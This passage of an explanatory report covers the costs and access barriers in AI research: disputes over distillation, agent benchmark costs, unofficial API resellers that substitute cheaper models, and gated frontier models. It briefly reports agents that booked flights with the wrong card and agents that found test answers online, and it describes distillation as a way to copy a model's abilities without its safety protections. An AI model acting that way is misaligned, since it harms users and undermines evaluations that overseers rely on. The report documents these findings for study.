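Anthropic's main argument is about safety. It builds protections into Claude against uses such as developing biological weapons, and a model trained on Claude's outputs may acquire the abilities without the protections. If the developer then publishes the weights, nobody can add the protections to every copy. Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines American export controls on advanced chips, because it gives foreign laboratories another way to catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest as well, since a rival can copy abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce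 AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google share the concern about rivals.

In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to calling distillation "theft" because a distiller never obtains the model's weights or code. Copyright does not help the companies, because an AI system cannot be an author and its outputs are protected only where a human contributed enough. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, also asks whether distillation is theft "or just learning" if nobody holds copyright in the outputs. Sokhansanj argues that trade secret law is hard to apply too, since anyone with an account can see ordinary answers. Distillation often breaks the provider's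 terms, but under American law that alone is generally not computer fraud, though using false identities to get around a ban might be.

One part of this argument has weakened since July. Sokhansanj wrote that the trade secret case would be different if distillers could obtain full, non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. In October, Anthropic said the amount of reasoning text distillers extracted was now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which implies that they had been getting some. This does not affect an academic dataset of ordinary answers, such as Alpaca's.

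Sokhansanj also doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to rivals' progress. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, yet it makes some of China's most powerful models. 许 describes a test that Anthropic has since published. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective. But 许 gives no score for the model before this training, so the test doesn't show how much of its ability came from Claude.

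For academics, the most important objection is probably Sokhansanj's argument that giving AI companies broad rights to stop others from learning from their models would leave AI development to a few firms with the most computing power and user data. AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing and benefited from published research and open-source software. Distillation also helps train small open models that universities can run. Instead of granting those rights, Sokhansanj would target fraudulent accounts and have a government institute study the safety risk before Congress considers anything stronger.

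Under that approach, the law would not restrict a project like Alpaca, but the companies' terms would stay the same. OpenAI can suspend or delete the account of anyone it decides has broken its terms, and its *Usage policies* (2026), updated on November 20, repeat that people who break its rules may lose access. A researcher who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to its support team.

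## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what it costs to study AI agents

Labelling a post takes one request and one short answer, but an AI agent works in many steps, and researchers who study agents pay for each one. A program gives a language model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and the model uses them until it finishes a task or stops without finishing it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of what it costs to study AI agents. The group, based at Princeton University, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 agent runs and spent about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open-weight models from DeepSeek. The agents had to fix bugs in real software, reproduce the results of scientific papers, find things on live websites and change airline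 bookings.

Kapoor and colleagues also varied the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and controls when it stops. Earlier tests had rarely used the same scaffold for several models, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from the model or the scaffold.

Costs vary widely around the $1.84 average. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches and reasoning, and the leaderboard uses 165 of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the most expensive single pass through these questions at $2,829, or about $17 a question, before any discount for repeated text. The median pass cost $140.

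An agent that keeps repeating steps can make a moderately priced model very expensive to use. The most expensive pass used OpenAI's o3 and got 28.5% of the questions right, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Another agent, built on Claude Opus 4, got 57.6% right for $1,686. In September 2025, o3 cost $2 per million input tokens, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15.

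Hugging Face also collected the bills for other agent benchmarks. These are the costs of testing one agent once:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | handles 50 requests from airline customers | $0.31–$180 |
| SciCode | writes code for 65 scientific problems | $0.12–$625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fixes 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | completes 300 tasks on live websites | $5–$1,610 |
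| GAIA | answers 165 questions | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replicates 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 |

The PaperBench figure includes $1,320 for a second model to grade the work. Because many groups could not afford the full benchmark, OpenAI, which created PaperBench, also made a version that costs about $4,200. The cheaper version leaves out running the code, so it cannot show whether the replication works.

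Even the Princeton group did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because it estimated that doing so would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else together. It tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. After discovering that one scaffold contained examples from the test itself, the group also threw away results that had cost $1,000, a loss that would have stopped a group with a budget of that size.

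### Why an agent costs more than an answer

A model has no memory of earlier requests, so at each step the scaffold has to resend the whole conversation, including every web page and error message so far. The bill therefore grows with the square of the session's length, as Cahid Arda Oz, a software engineer at the database company Upstash, explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first request then contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the tenth 20,000, which makes 110,000 in total. If each step adds *t* tokens and the agent takes *n* steps, the total input is

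*t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

With 20 steps the total is 420,000 tokens, almost four times the total for 10 steps. The leaderboard's runs used more than 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per run, compared with a few hundred for a request to label a social media post.

Providers reduce this cost through caching, which means they store the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its most capable generally available model at $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. Some of the leaderboard's cost figures are too high because Kapoor and colleagues counted cached text at full price in one of their main scaffolds for software tasks.

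In their tests on SciCode, running OpenAI's o4-mini on the 65 problems cost $1.74 when it simply wrote its solutions and $46.30, about 27 times as much, when it worked as an agent that could also run code and search Wikipedia. The agent solved three problems instead of six, but chance could explain the difference.

Two scaffolds can also produce similar results at very different prices. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold completed 42.3% of the tasks for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in another completed 40% for $1,577. Finding the cheap combination may take several attempts, and a team with money for only one has to guess.

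### Why one run is not enough

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Researchers therefore have to run each task several times to distinguish a real difference between two agents from luck. The random error from this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it costs four times as much.

Kapoor and colleagues could not afford repeated runs, so most of their results come from single runs. Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times would have raised the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, each task is worth two percentage points, so a four-point lead is a difference of two tasks, which might come out differently in another run.

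Repeating a test can change the conclusion as well as make it more precise. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench result in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent book flights needs the second number, which costs eight times as much to measure.

The Princeton group's leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs by April 2026. The team has stopped adding new models while it measures reliability, according to the project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*.

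Researchers with small accounts can also get worse data. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute and how much it can spend. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier, and larger studies needed special approval. If an agent reaches a limit and its scaffold does not retry, the benchmark records a wrong answer, which makes the model look less capable than it is. Researchers with lower limits are more likely to get this error.

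Repeated tests also have to run on the same model, but a company that hosts another developer's open-weight model can change the version it serves. Together AI, for example, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day that version came out, so tests from before and after the change are not comparable.

### Two budgets at current prices

Researchers can estimate the bill for a study before they start:

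cost = items × repeats × models × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts are averages for one item. For an agent, the input tokens include everything that the scaffold sends again.

Claude Fable 5.2 is an example of an expensive model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, costs $1 and $5, according to Oz. Anthropic charges less than $1 per million input tokens for the newer Haiku 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so a careful buyer may pay less than the Haiku figures below.

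For the political scientists' 50,000 posts, assume that each request contains 400 tokens of instructions and a post of 100 tokens, and that the model replies with a label of 10 tokens. With one repeat and one model, Fable costs

50,000 × (500 × $0.000008 + 10 × $0.00004) = $220.

The same job costs $27.50 with Haiku. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists a 50% discount for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. At the same discount, the job would cost $110 with Fable and $13.75 with Haiku.

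This assumes that the models answer without reasoning first. Providers bill reasoning as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. If Fable wrote 300 tokens of reasoning about each post, the job would cost $820 instead of $220. Reducing the amount of reasoning, where the model allows it, may therefore save more than the batch discount.

For the agent, MLE-bench provides realistic numbers. In one pass through its 75 competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million. The agent also trains models of its own, which takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, or $2,700 at Hugging Face's rate of $1.50 an hour. If today's models used the same number of tokens, the bills would be:

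| Study | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| labelling 50,000 posts | $220 | $27.50 |
| the same, as a batch | $110 | $13.75 |
| MLE-bench, one pass, tokens only | $1,620 | $202.50 |
| MLE-bench, three passes, tokens only | $4,860 | $607.50 |
| MLE-bench, three passes, with processors | $12,960 | $8,707.50 |

Haiku costs an eighth as much as Fable in every row except the last. There it costs two-thirds as much, because the processors cost the same whichever model uses them.

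The batch discount hardly helps with agents, because an agent cannot choose its next step until it has the result of the last one. A run of 50 steps would have to wait for 50 batches. Caching helps much more. If 90% of the input in one pass came from the cache, Fable's input would cost about $125 instead of $1,020, plus a surcharge for storing the text. Anthropic lets customers combine the cache and batch discounts, which could make it very cheap to send a long set of labelling instructions repeatedly.

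### The extra cost of some languages

These budgets assume posts in English. A model's developer builds its tokens from sequences of characters that occur often in a large collection of text, much of which is usually English. A common English word is therefore often one token. A word in a language that was rare in the collection may take many tokens, and even a single letter in some scripts may take more than one.

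*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia et al., 2023) tested the effect on OpenAI's prices in 22 languages. Speakers of many of these languages paid more than English speakers for the same content and got poorer results. They also tended to live in regions where the API was already less affordable.

The difference has since narrowed, at least for some models. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published the number of tokens in a sample passage under its old and new methods of splitting text. The Gujarati version fell from 145 tokens to 33 and the English version from 27 to 24, so Gujarati went from needing more than five times as many tokens as English to about 1.4 times as many. One short passage isn't enough to estimate the cost of a whole study, and each company splits text in its own way, so a team should count the tokens in a sample of its own data.

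Researchers can use the formula to estimate how much this matters for a particular design. If the 50,000 posts needed three times as many tokens as English ones but the instructions stayed in English, each request would grow from 500 tokens to 700, and the bill for Fable would rise by about a third, from $220 to $300. An agent that reads, reasons and writes in the more expensive language would cost about three times as much, because nearly everything it processes would need the extra tokens.

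### Cheaper abilities and dearer new models

Reports that AI is rapidly getting cheaper and reports that it is getting more expensive are both right. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends with the same data in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the price of running each model on three tests (difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software problems) by combining archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model had used.

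They then estimated how the price changes over time for models with the same score:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error.

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where another percentage point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in price at a constant score. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for models that offered the best value at the time, and at roughly half that rate among all models. The estimate for software problems is the least certain because it comes from only 21 prices.

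Over the same period, the price of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Tokens generally became cheaper, but the best models became larger and generated much more reasoning before answering.

Suppose a test costs $1,000 on the best model available today. If both trends continued, a researcher could get the same score next year for $100 to $200, but running the test on next year's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

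The political scientists benefit from the first trend because they need a model that labels posts well enough, and each year a cheaper one can do it. Some of the savings don't depend on the large American companies, since Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and medium prices, though the most accurate models were mostly proprietary.

The second trend affects researchers who study what the newest models can do or what harm they might cause. They can't substitute last year's model at a tenth of the price, just as they couldn't use Llama to study ChatGPT. Teams that want to reproduce an earlier study need the original version, so they save money only if the provider lowers that version's price, as OpenAI did when it cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release.

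Costs have risen on average, but some new models cost less to run than their predecessors. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% for $412. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 77.8% for $87, according to Princeton University, although it also had a better scaffold. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, which will make a study cheaper only if the new model doesn't use many more tokens.

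### Who can pay

Hugging Face argues that for academics, government safety institutes and journalists who want to test the best models, money is now a tighter limit than technical ability. A single expensive pass of GAIA can cost more than a doctoral student's annual travel budget. A publishable comparison of six agents on PaperBench, with three passes each, would cost more than $150,000. If only the companies that build the models can pay for reliable tests, the public has to trust the results those companies report.

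The leaderboard itself depended on outside money. Several foundations and Princeton paid for it, and OpenAI and Google contributed API credits.

The same bills are much harder to afford in poorer countries. The World Bank's 2025 classification defined low-income countries as those with a national income of $1,135 or less per person a year. The most expensive GAIA pass cost two and a half times that amount, and the median pass cost about six weeks of that income. Average income is only a rough guide to what a laboratory can spend, especially where foreign grants pay for much of the research. But a laboratory in such a country pays the same dollar price per token as Princeton, while its salaries and most of its other local costs are lower. It may be able to afford $13.75 to label 50,000 posts with Haiku, but not three passes of MLE-bench.

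A grant doesn't always solve the problem. Hugging Face points out that universities do not currently budget for repeated tests of this kind as research computing. A fixed grant also suits a known expense, such as a server, better than the cost of running agents, which is hard to predict when a researcher applies. Prices can change by 80% before the money arrives, and nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will take or how often it will get stuck.

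### Smaller tests and shared records

Many benchmarks contain more questions than researchers need to rank models. HELM, a large test of language models that Stanford University released in 2022, cost up to $10,926 per model in API fees. Hugging Face reports that later researchers cut the computing it required by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking. Another group reduced MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

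Agent benchmarks are much harder to shorten. They often have only 50 or 100 tasks, and each task that is kept still requires a full run. Ndzomga used results from eight benchmarks and more than 70 model configurations to look for tasks to drop. The method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents have solved.

The reasoning comes from the theory of educational testing. The information a task gives about agents' relative ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of agents that solve it. This product is 0.25 for a task that half of the agents solve and 0.05 for one that 95% solve. A task that all or none of the agents solve gives no information about which agent is better.

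The method removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. Hugging Face rounds this to between 2 and 3.5. GAIA shrank from 165 questions to 82, which typically saved $70 per agent. The short and full versions produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Scores were harder to predict than rankings. When Ndzomga tried to predict an agent's score on the full benchmark from a selection of tasks, the predictions became much less accurate for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The short tests are therefore suitable for a leaderboard, which ranks agents, but much less suitable for a researcher who wants to estimate a rate, such as how often an agent charges the wrong credit card.

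Somebody also has to pay to run the full benchmark first. Ndzomga estimates that it takes five to ten agents, each run on every task, to find out which tasks to keep. A team that designs a new benchmark, perhaps in a language that no existing one covers, has no earlier results to use. Ndzomga therefore asks the people who run benchmarks to publish every agent's result on every task, which most don't do.

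Sharing complete records could save more money than shortening the tests. Hugging Face complains that companies, academics and auditors often pay for nearly identical runs, then publish only a final score, which nobody can build on. Kapoor and colleagues released the full records of all their runs. They had used these records to find agents that booked flights with the wrong card and eight cases in which an agent came across the answer to a test question online. Other researchers could search the same records for different behaviour without paying for new runs, though searching thousands of records with a language model, as the Princeton group did, also costs money.

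Researchers can use the records to study only the models and tasks that the Princeton group chose. The group stopped adding models months before Fable 5.2 came out, so anyone who wants to study that model as an agent has to find another source or pay for new runs.

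## Unofficial resellers: 187 papers built on unverified access

A laboratory that can afford thousands of agent runs may still be unable to buy them because of where it is. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria off their lists of supported places. On some other countries, OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories*, Google's list for the Gemini API and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* differ:

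| Country | OpenAI API | Gemini API | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | no | yes | no |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | yes | no | no |
| Ethiopia, DR Congo, Sudan, Somalia, Yemen | yes | yes | no |

Anthropic's list covers the Claude app, so its API may serve a slightly different set of countries.

China matters most here because its researchers publish so much. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 55.5% of papers from China used a closed model, although none of the three companies serves the mainland. Some of those researchers probably worked with colleagues abroad or used an authorised cloud service. Others used unofficial resellers.

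### Ownership and payment

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A laboratory that a Chinese company runs in Singapore therefore loses access, while a Chinese national at a Singaporean university keeps it because the rule concerns ownership rather than nationality.

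Anthropic gives legal, regulatory and security reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic fears that such companies would use its models for military purposes or distill them into competing ones. These reasons seem weak for a linguist who wants labels for old newspaper articles, but a provider can't easily tell from the requests alone who will benefit from the answers.

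American sanctions explain some of the gaps in the lists, though perhaps not all. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a user points out that the US Treasury announced the end of its comprehensive embargo on Syria in December 2025. Syria was still missing from OpenAI's list in June 2026.

Payment can exclude people who live in supported countries. OpenAI blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. So a Russian historian who has moved to Armenia, which all three companies serve, can't use a Russian bank card. OpenAI also warns that people may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported country, which could interrupt an Iranian doctoral student's work during a visit home. Anthropic may ban an account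 after an identity check if the user created it from an unsupported location, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

### From 92 projects to 187 papers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call the unofficial resellers shadow APIs. They define a shadow API as a service that uses the seller's own credentials to sell access to a named model, gets around the provider's regional limits and does not document where it sends requests. This definition excludes Microsoft's Azure, which openly sells OpenAI's models, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses where it sends requests.

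One study looked at how many researchers use shadow APIs, starting with the papers that two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL, accepted in 2024. Of these papers, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects used a commercial LLM API. In 21 of the 92 (22.8%), the code sent requests to a shadow API.

Zhang and colleagues then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for the same addresses. Some of the projects they found used other shadow APIs, so they repeated the search until they found nothing new. In total, they identified 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers, and most of the authors worked in regions such as China. By December 2025, the work associated with the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations.

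Only the 22.8% figure estimates how common the practice is, and with 92 projects the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 32%. The 187 papers cannot be converted into a share because the total they came from is unknown. They exclude every project without public code. They may also include some whose published results came from the official API, since a reseller's address in the code does not prove that the experiments used it.

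Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had closed by spring 2026, so anyone halfway through a study with one of them had to start again elsewhere.

### The same questions to both

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues bought access to three of the popular services, which they call A, E and H. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). Service E also sold versions labelled as degraded or unstable, so the researchers chose the ones labelled as official. They sent each question three times to both the reseller and the official API, with the same prompts and, where possible, the same settings.

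In mathematics and science, average scores were lower than through the official APIs by 2.6 percentage points for service E, 6.5 for H and 9.8 for A. Some models did far worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 40 points lower on competition mathematics when Zhang and colleagues reached it through service A.

The largest drop was in medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from the American medical licensing exam correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of the 1,273 questions, it answered 619 correctly through Google's API but not through service A, and only 22 the other way around, a difference that chance can't explain. GPT-5 mini, however, scored slightly higher through service A than through OpenAI.

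The resellers' models also responded differently to harmful requests, sometimes more safely than the official ones and sometimes less. A safety study that used a reseller could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk of the model it names.

### Naming the model behind the answers

Different answers do not reveal which model wrote them. To identify the models, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a program that asks a few carefully chosen questions and measures how far the answers are from those of known models, 60 in this case. The closest model is the match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest model was not the one that the reseller advertised:

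| Advertised model | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A, E |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | an earlier DeepSeek model | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason first | A, H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a more expensive model | A |
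| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a more expensive model | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer and more expensive model | A, E |

The matches with small open-weight models fit what a reseller would do to cut costs. But in the last four cases, the reseller would have supplied a better model than the customer ordered, which would not have saved it money.

The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also hard to believe. On competition mathematics, these two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, much closer than such a small model should come. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tests. It seems more likely that LLMmap misidentified the model. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on verifying models in coding services, explains that this can happen because the database stores each model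 in only one configuration, so an altered version of the right model may match a different model more closely.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing, which does not try to name the model. It tests whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution, that is, whether both sources produce the same answers with the same frequencies. If *k* measures how similar two texts are, the test compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between them:

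D = mean *k*(official, official) + mean *k*(reseller, reseller) − 2 × mean *k*(official, reseller).

D is close to zero if both sources behave alike. To find out how large D could get by chance, a program can shuffle the texts between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. The sources count as different if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one. This happened in 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 for service A, 14 of 22 for H and 7 of 22 for E.

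To measure how often the two methods are wrong, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three that secretly ran another model:

| Method | Honest endpoint wrongly flagged | Substitution missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

At an error rate of 3%, LLMmap would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so random error can't account for the 11 it flagged. But none of the test endpoints ran the right model with extra instructions or less reasoning, as a real reseller might, so the error rate for real resellers could be much higher.

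### Different answers, uncertain causes

The audit therefore shows that the resellers' outputs often differ from the official ones. Model substitution is an inference, and the evidence for it is stronger for some endpoints than for others. GPT-4o mini at service H is one of the stronger cases because it matched a cheap model, failed the distribution test and did much worse at mathematics.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed identification at all three services, so its drop in medical accuracy, the most striking result, is not evidence of substitution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. The three services also had almost identical scores, which may mean that they bought from the same supplier. Whatever the cause, a paper that reported 37% as Gemini's score would be wrong.

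Nobody knows which of the 187 papers contain wrong findings. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any of them, partly to protect the authors' anonymity. The team examined only three of the 17 services, well after the 2024 conference papers came out.

The damage to a paper depends on what it used the model for. If the political scientists had labelled their 50,000 posts through a reseller and checked a sample by hand, at worst they would have named the wrong model, provided that the reseller did not switch models partway through. The problem is much bigger for a paper about how GPT-4 behaves, because its results may describe a different model.

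Zhang and colleagues estimate that rerunning a paper takes $50 to $500 in fees and about 40 hours of work. Some papers can't be rerun even with the money, because OpenAI's API no longer offers several of the models that researchers used in 2023 and 2024, and some of the resellers are gone too.

### Twenty more resellers in 2026

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly but cheaper models usually got wrong, and asked each question five times. They flagged a reseller if its accuracy differed from the official API's by more than chance would explain.

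They flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and accuracy and considered the idea refuted, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a link. A low price may be a warning sign, but paying full price or more doesn't guarantee quality. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI and Google did, so some of its customers paid more for a worse product.

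The largest gap was at a cheap reseller, where the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% through Anthropic's own API. Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the reseller sold a different model, because hidden instructions can also have a large effect. In an early trial, Opus went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing.

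When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. One reseller that charged the official price passed the first time and failed the second. When asked the same question repeatedly in the second test, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature. The reseller may have begun sending some of its traffic to an older model. A study that runs for several weeks could therefore mix data from two models without anyone noticing.

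Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API. For one question, the official API counted 36 tokens and one of these resellers counted 4,418. That reseller charged by its own count, though most of the extra tokens were cached, and cached tokens usually cost less. The reseller may have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently.

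Wu and colleagues note that a reseller can read and store every request, a risk that comparing answers cannot detect. If the requests contain interviews or patients' notes, the researchers have passed them to a stranger, probably without the participants' consent.

### Checking which model answered

Checking a reseller has become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often. Five such questions, with 250 requests in total, detected most substitutions among 16 models, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents.

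Each of the five questions gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sources behave alike. The method then combines them. With equal weights, the calculation is

T = mean of tan((0.5 − *p*ⱼ) × π), and combined *p* ≈ 0.5 − arctan(T) / π.

Suppose one question gives a *p*-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5. The four add nothing to T because tan(0) is 0. T is then 318.3 / 5, or about 63.7, and the combined *p*-value is 0.005. One question can therefore expose a reseller even if the two models answer the other four alike.

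*KBF* (2026) instead uses facts that a model only just knows or only just gets wrong. It caught all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms on 16 endpoints without substitutions. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tests an even simpler method, comparing how many tokens two endpoints count in the same texts. The method sorted the first 12 pairs of models perfectly, but then recognised only two of four new pairs from the same family. A dishonest reseller could also falsify the counts.

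Resellers are much harder to catch when they substitute only some of the answers. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that mixed answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, into those of GPT-6 Astra. Their test flagged the reseller 78% of the time when half of the answers came from Luna, but only 4% of the time when a quarter did. A reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

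Honest resellers can also fail an audit. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes in settings made some models fail their test, and they say the test cannot determine why two endpoints differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that providers choose many settings without documenting them, so an audit against a single reference cannot distinguish these choices from model substitution.

Excluded researchers have trouble verifying a reseller's proprietary model mainly because the test requires official answers for comparison. A researcher in Shanghai who uses a reseller because OpenAI does not serve China can't get those answers from OpenAI either. They would need a colleague in a supported country to collect them, and that colleague could run the experiment instead.

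### Who is responsible

Zhang and colleagues do not consider using a shadow API to be misconduct in itself. Official access can be expensive or unavailable, researchers are under pressure to publish, and no rule required the authors to verify their source. The risks were not widely known when most of them wrote their papers. Zhang and colleagues therefore withheld titles and names, and wrote to the authors suggesting they check their results or rerun them through the official API.

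Leaving the reseller out of the paper is harder to excuse than a doctoral student using the same address as everyone else in the laboratory. Somebody on the team chose an address that was not OpenAI's, and the paper could disclose this in one sentence. Without that disclosure, readers have no reason to doubt that the results came from the model the paper names.

Authors have a reason not to name a reseller, since doing so may mean admitting that they broke a provider's regional rules. If journals punished reseller use, they would probably learn about fewer cases. Readers would get more of the information they need if journals asked for disclosure and punished only concealment.

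Reviewers could have noticed the resellers' addresses in public code, but few read code that closely, and nobody had asked them to look. Zhang and colleagues want conferences to treat an undisclosed reseller like a dataset of unknown origin.

A reseller that knowingly sells one model under another's name is more to blame than any of its customers. The audit can't show that any reseller did this knowingly, since its supplier may have deceived it. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when the answers match a specific other model, but they draw no conclusion about intent.

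The restrictions and prices set by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic create much of the demand for resellers, although the companies did not cause the deception and sanctions limit whom they can serve. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics, collaborations in which co-authors in supported countries run the requests, and a service that lets outsiders check which model they are using. Providers could also attach a digital signature to each answer, so that readers could confirm its origin even if it came through a reseller. Providers have little commercial reason to do this for people they refuse to serve, but signatures would also help paying customers prove which model produced their data.

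## Fable 5, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: access by approval

Researchers who live in a supported country and can pay the official price may still be unable to use the newest models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a new model first to organisations they had chosen. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw another model from all customers for almost three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
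|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | about 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | all customers, with filters |
| June 9 | Claude Mythos 5 | organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | no customers |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
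| July 1 | Fable 5 | all customers again |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | "a limited set of organizations", with other customers to follow within days |

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations find and repair flaws in important software before attackers discover them. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Labelling the political scientists' 50,000 posts would have cost about $690, which many research grants could cover, but researchers could not buy a place in the programme.

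Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user when this happens. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters.

### The suspension of June 12

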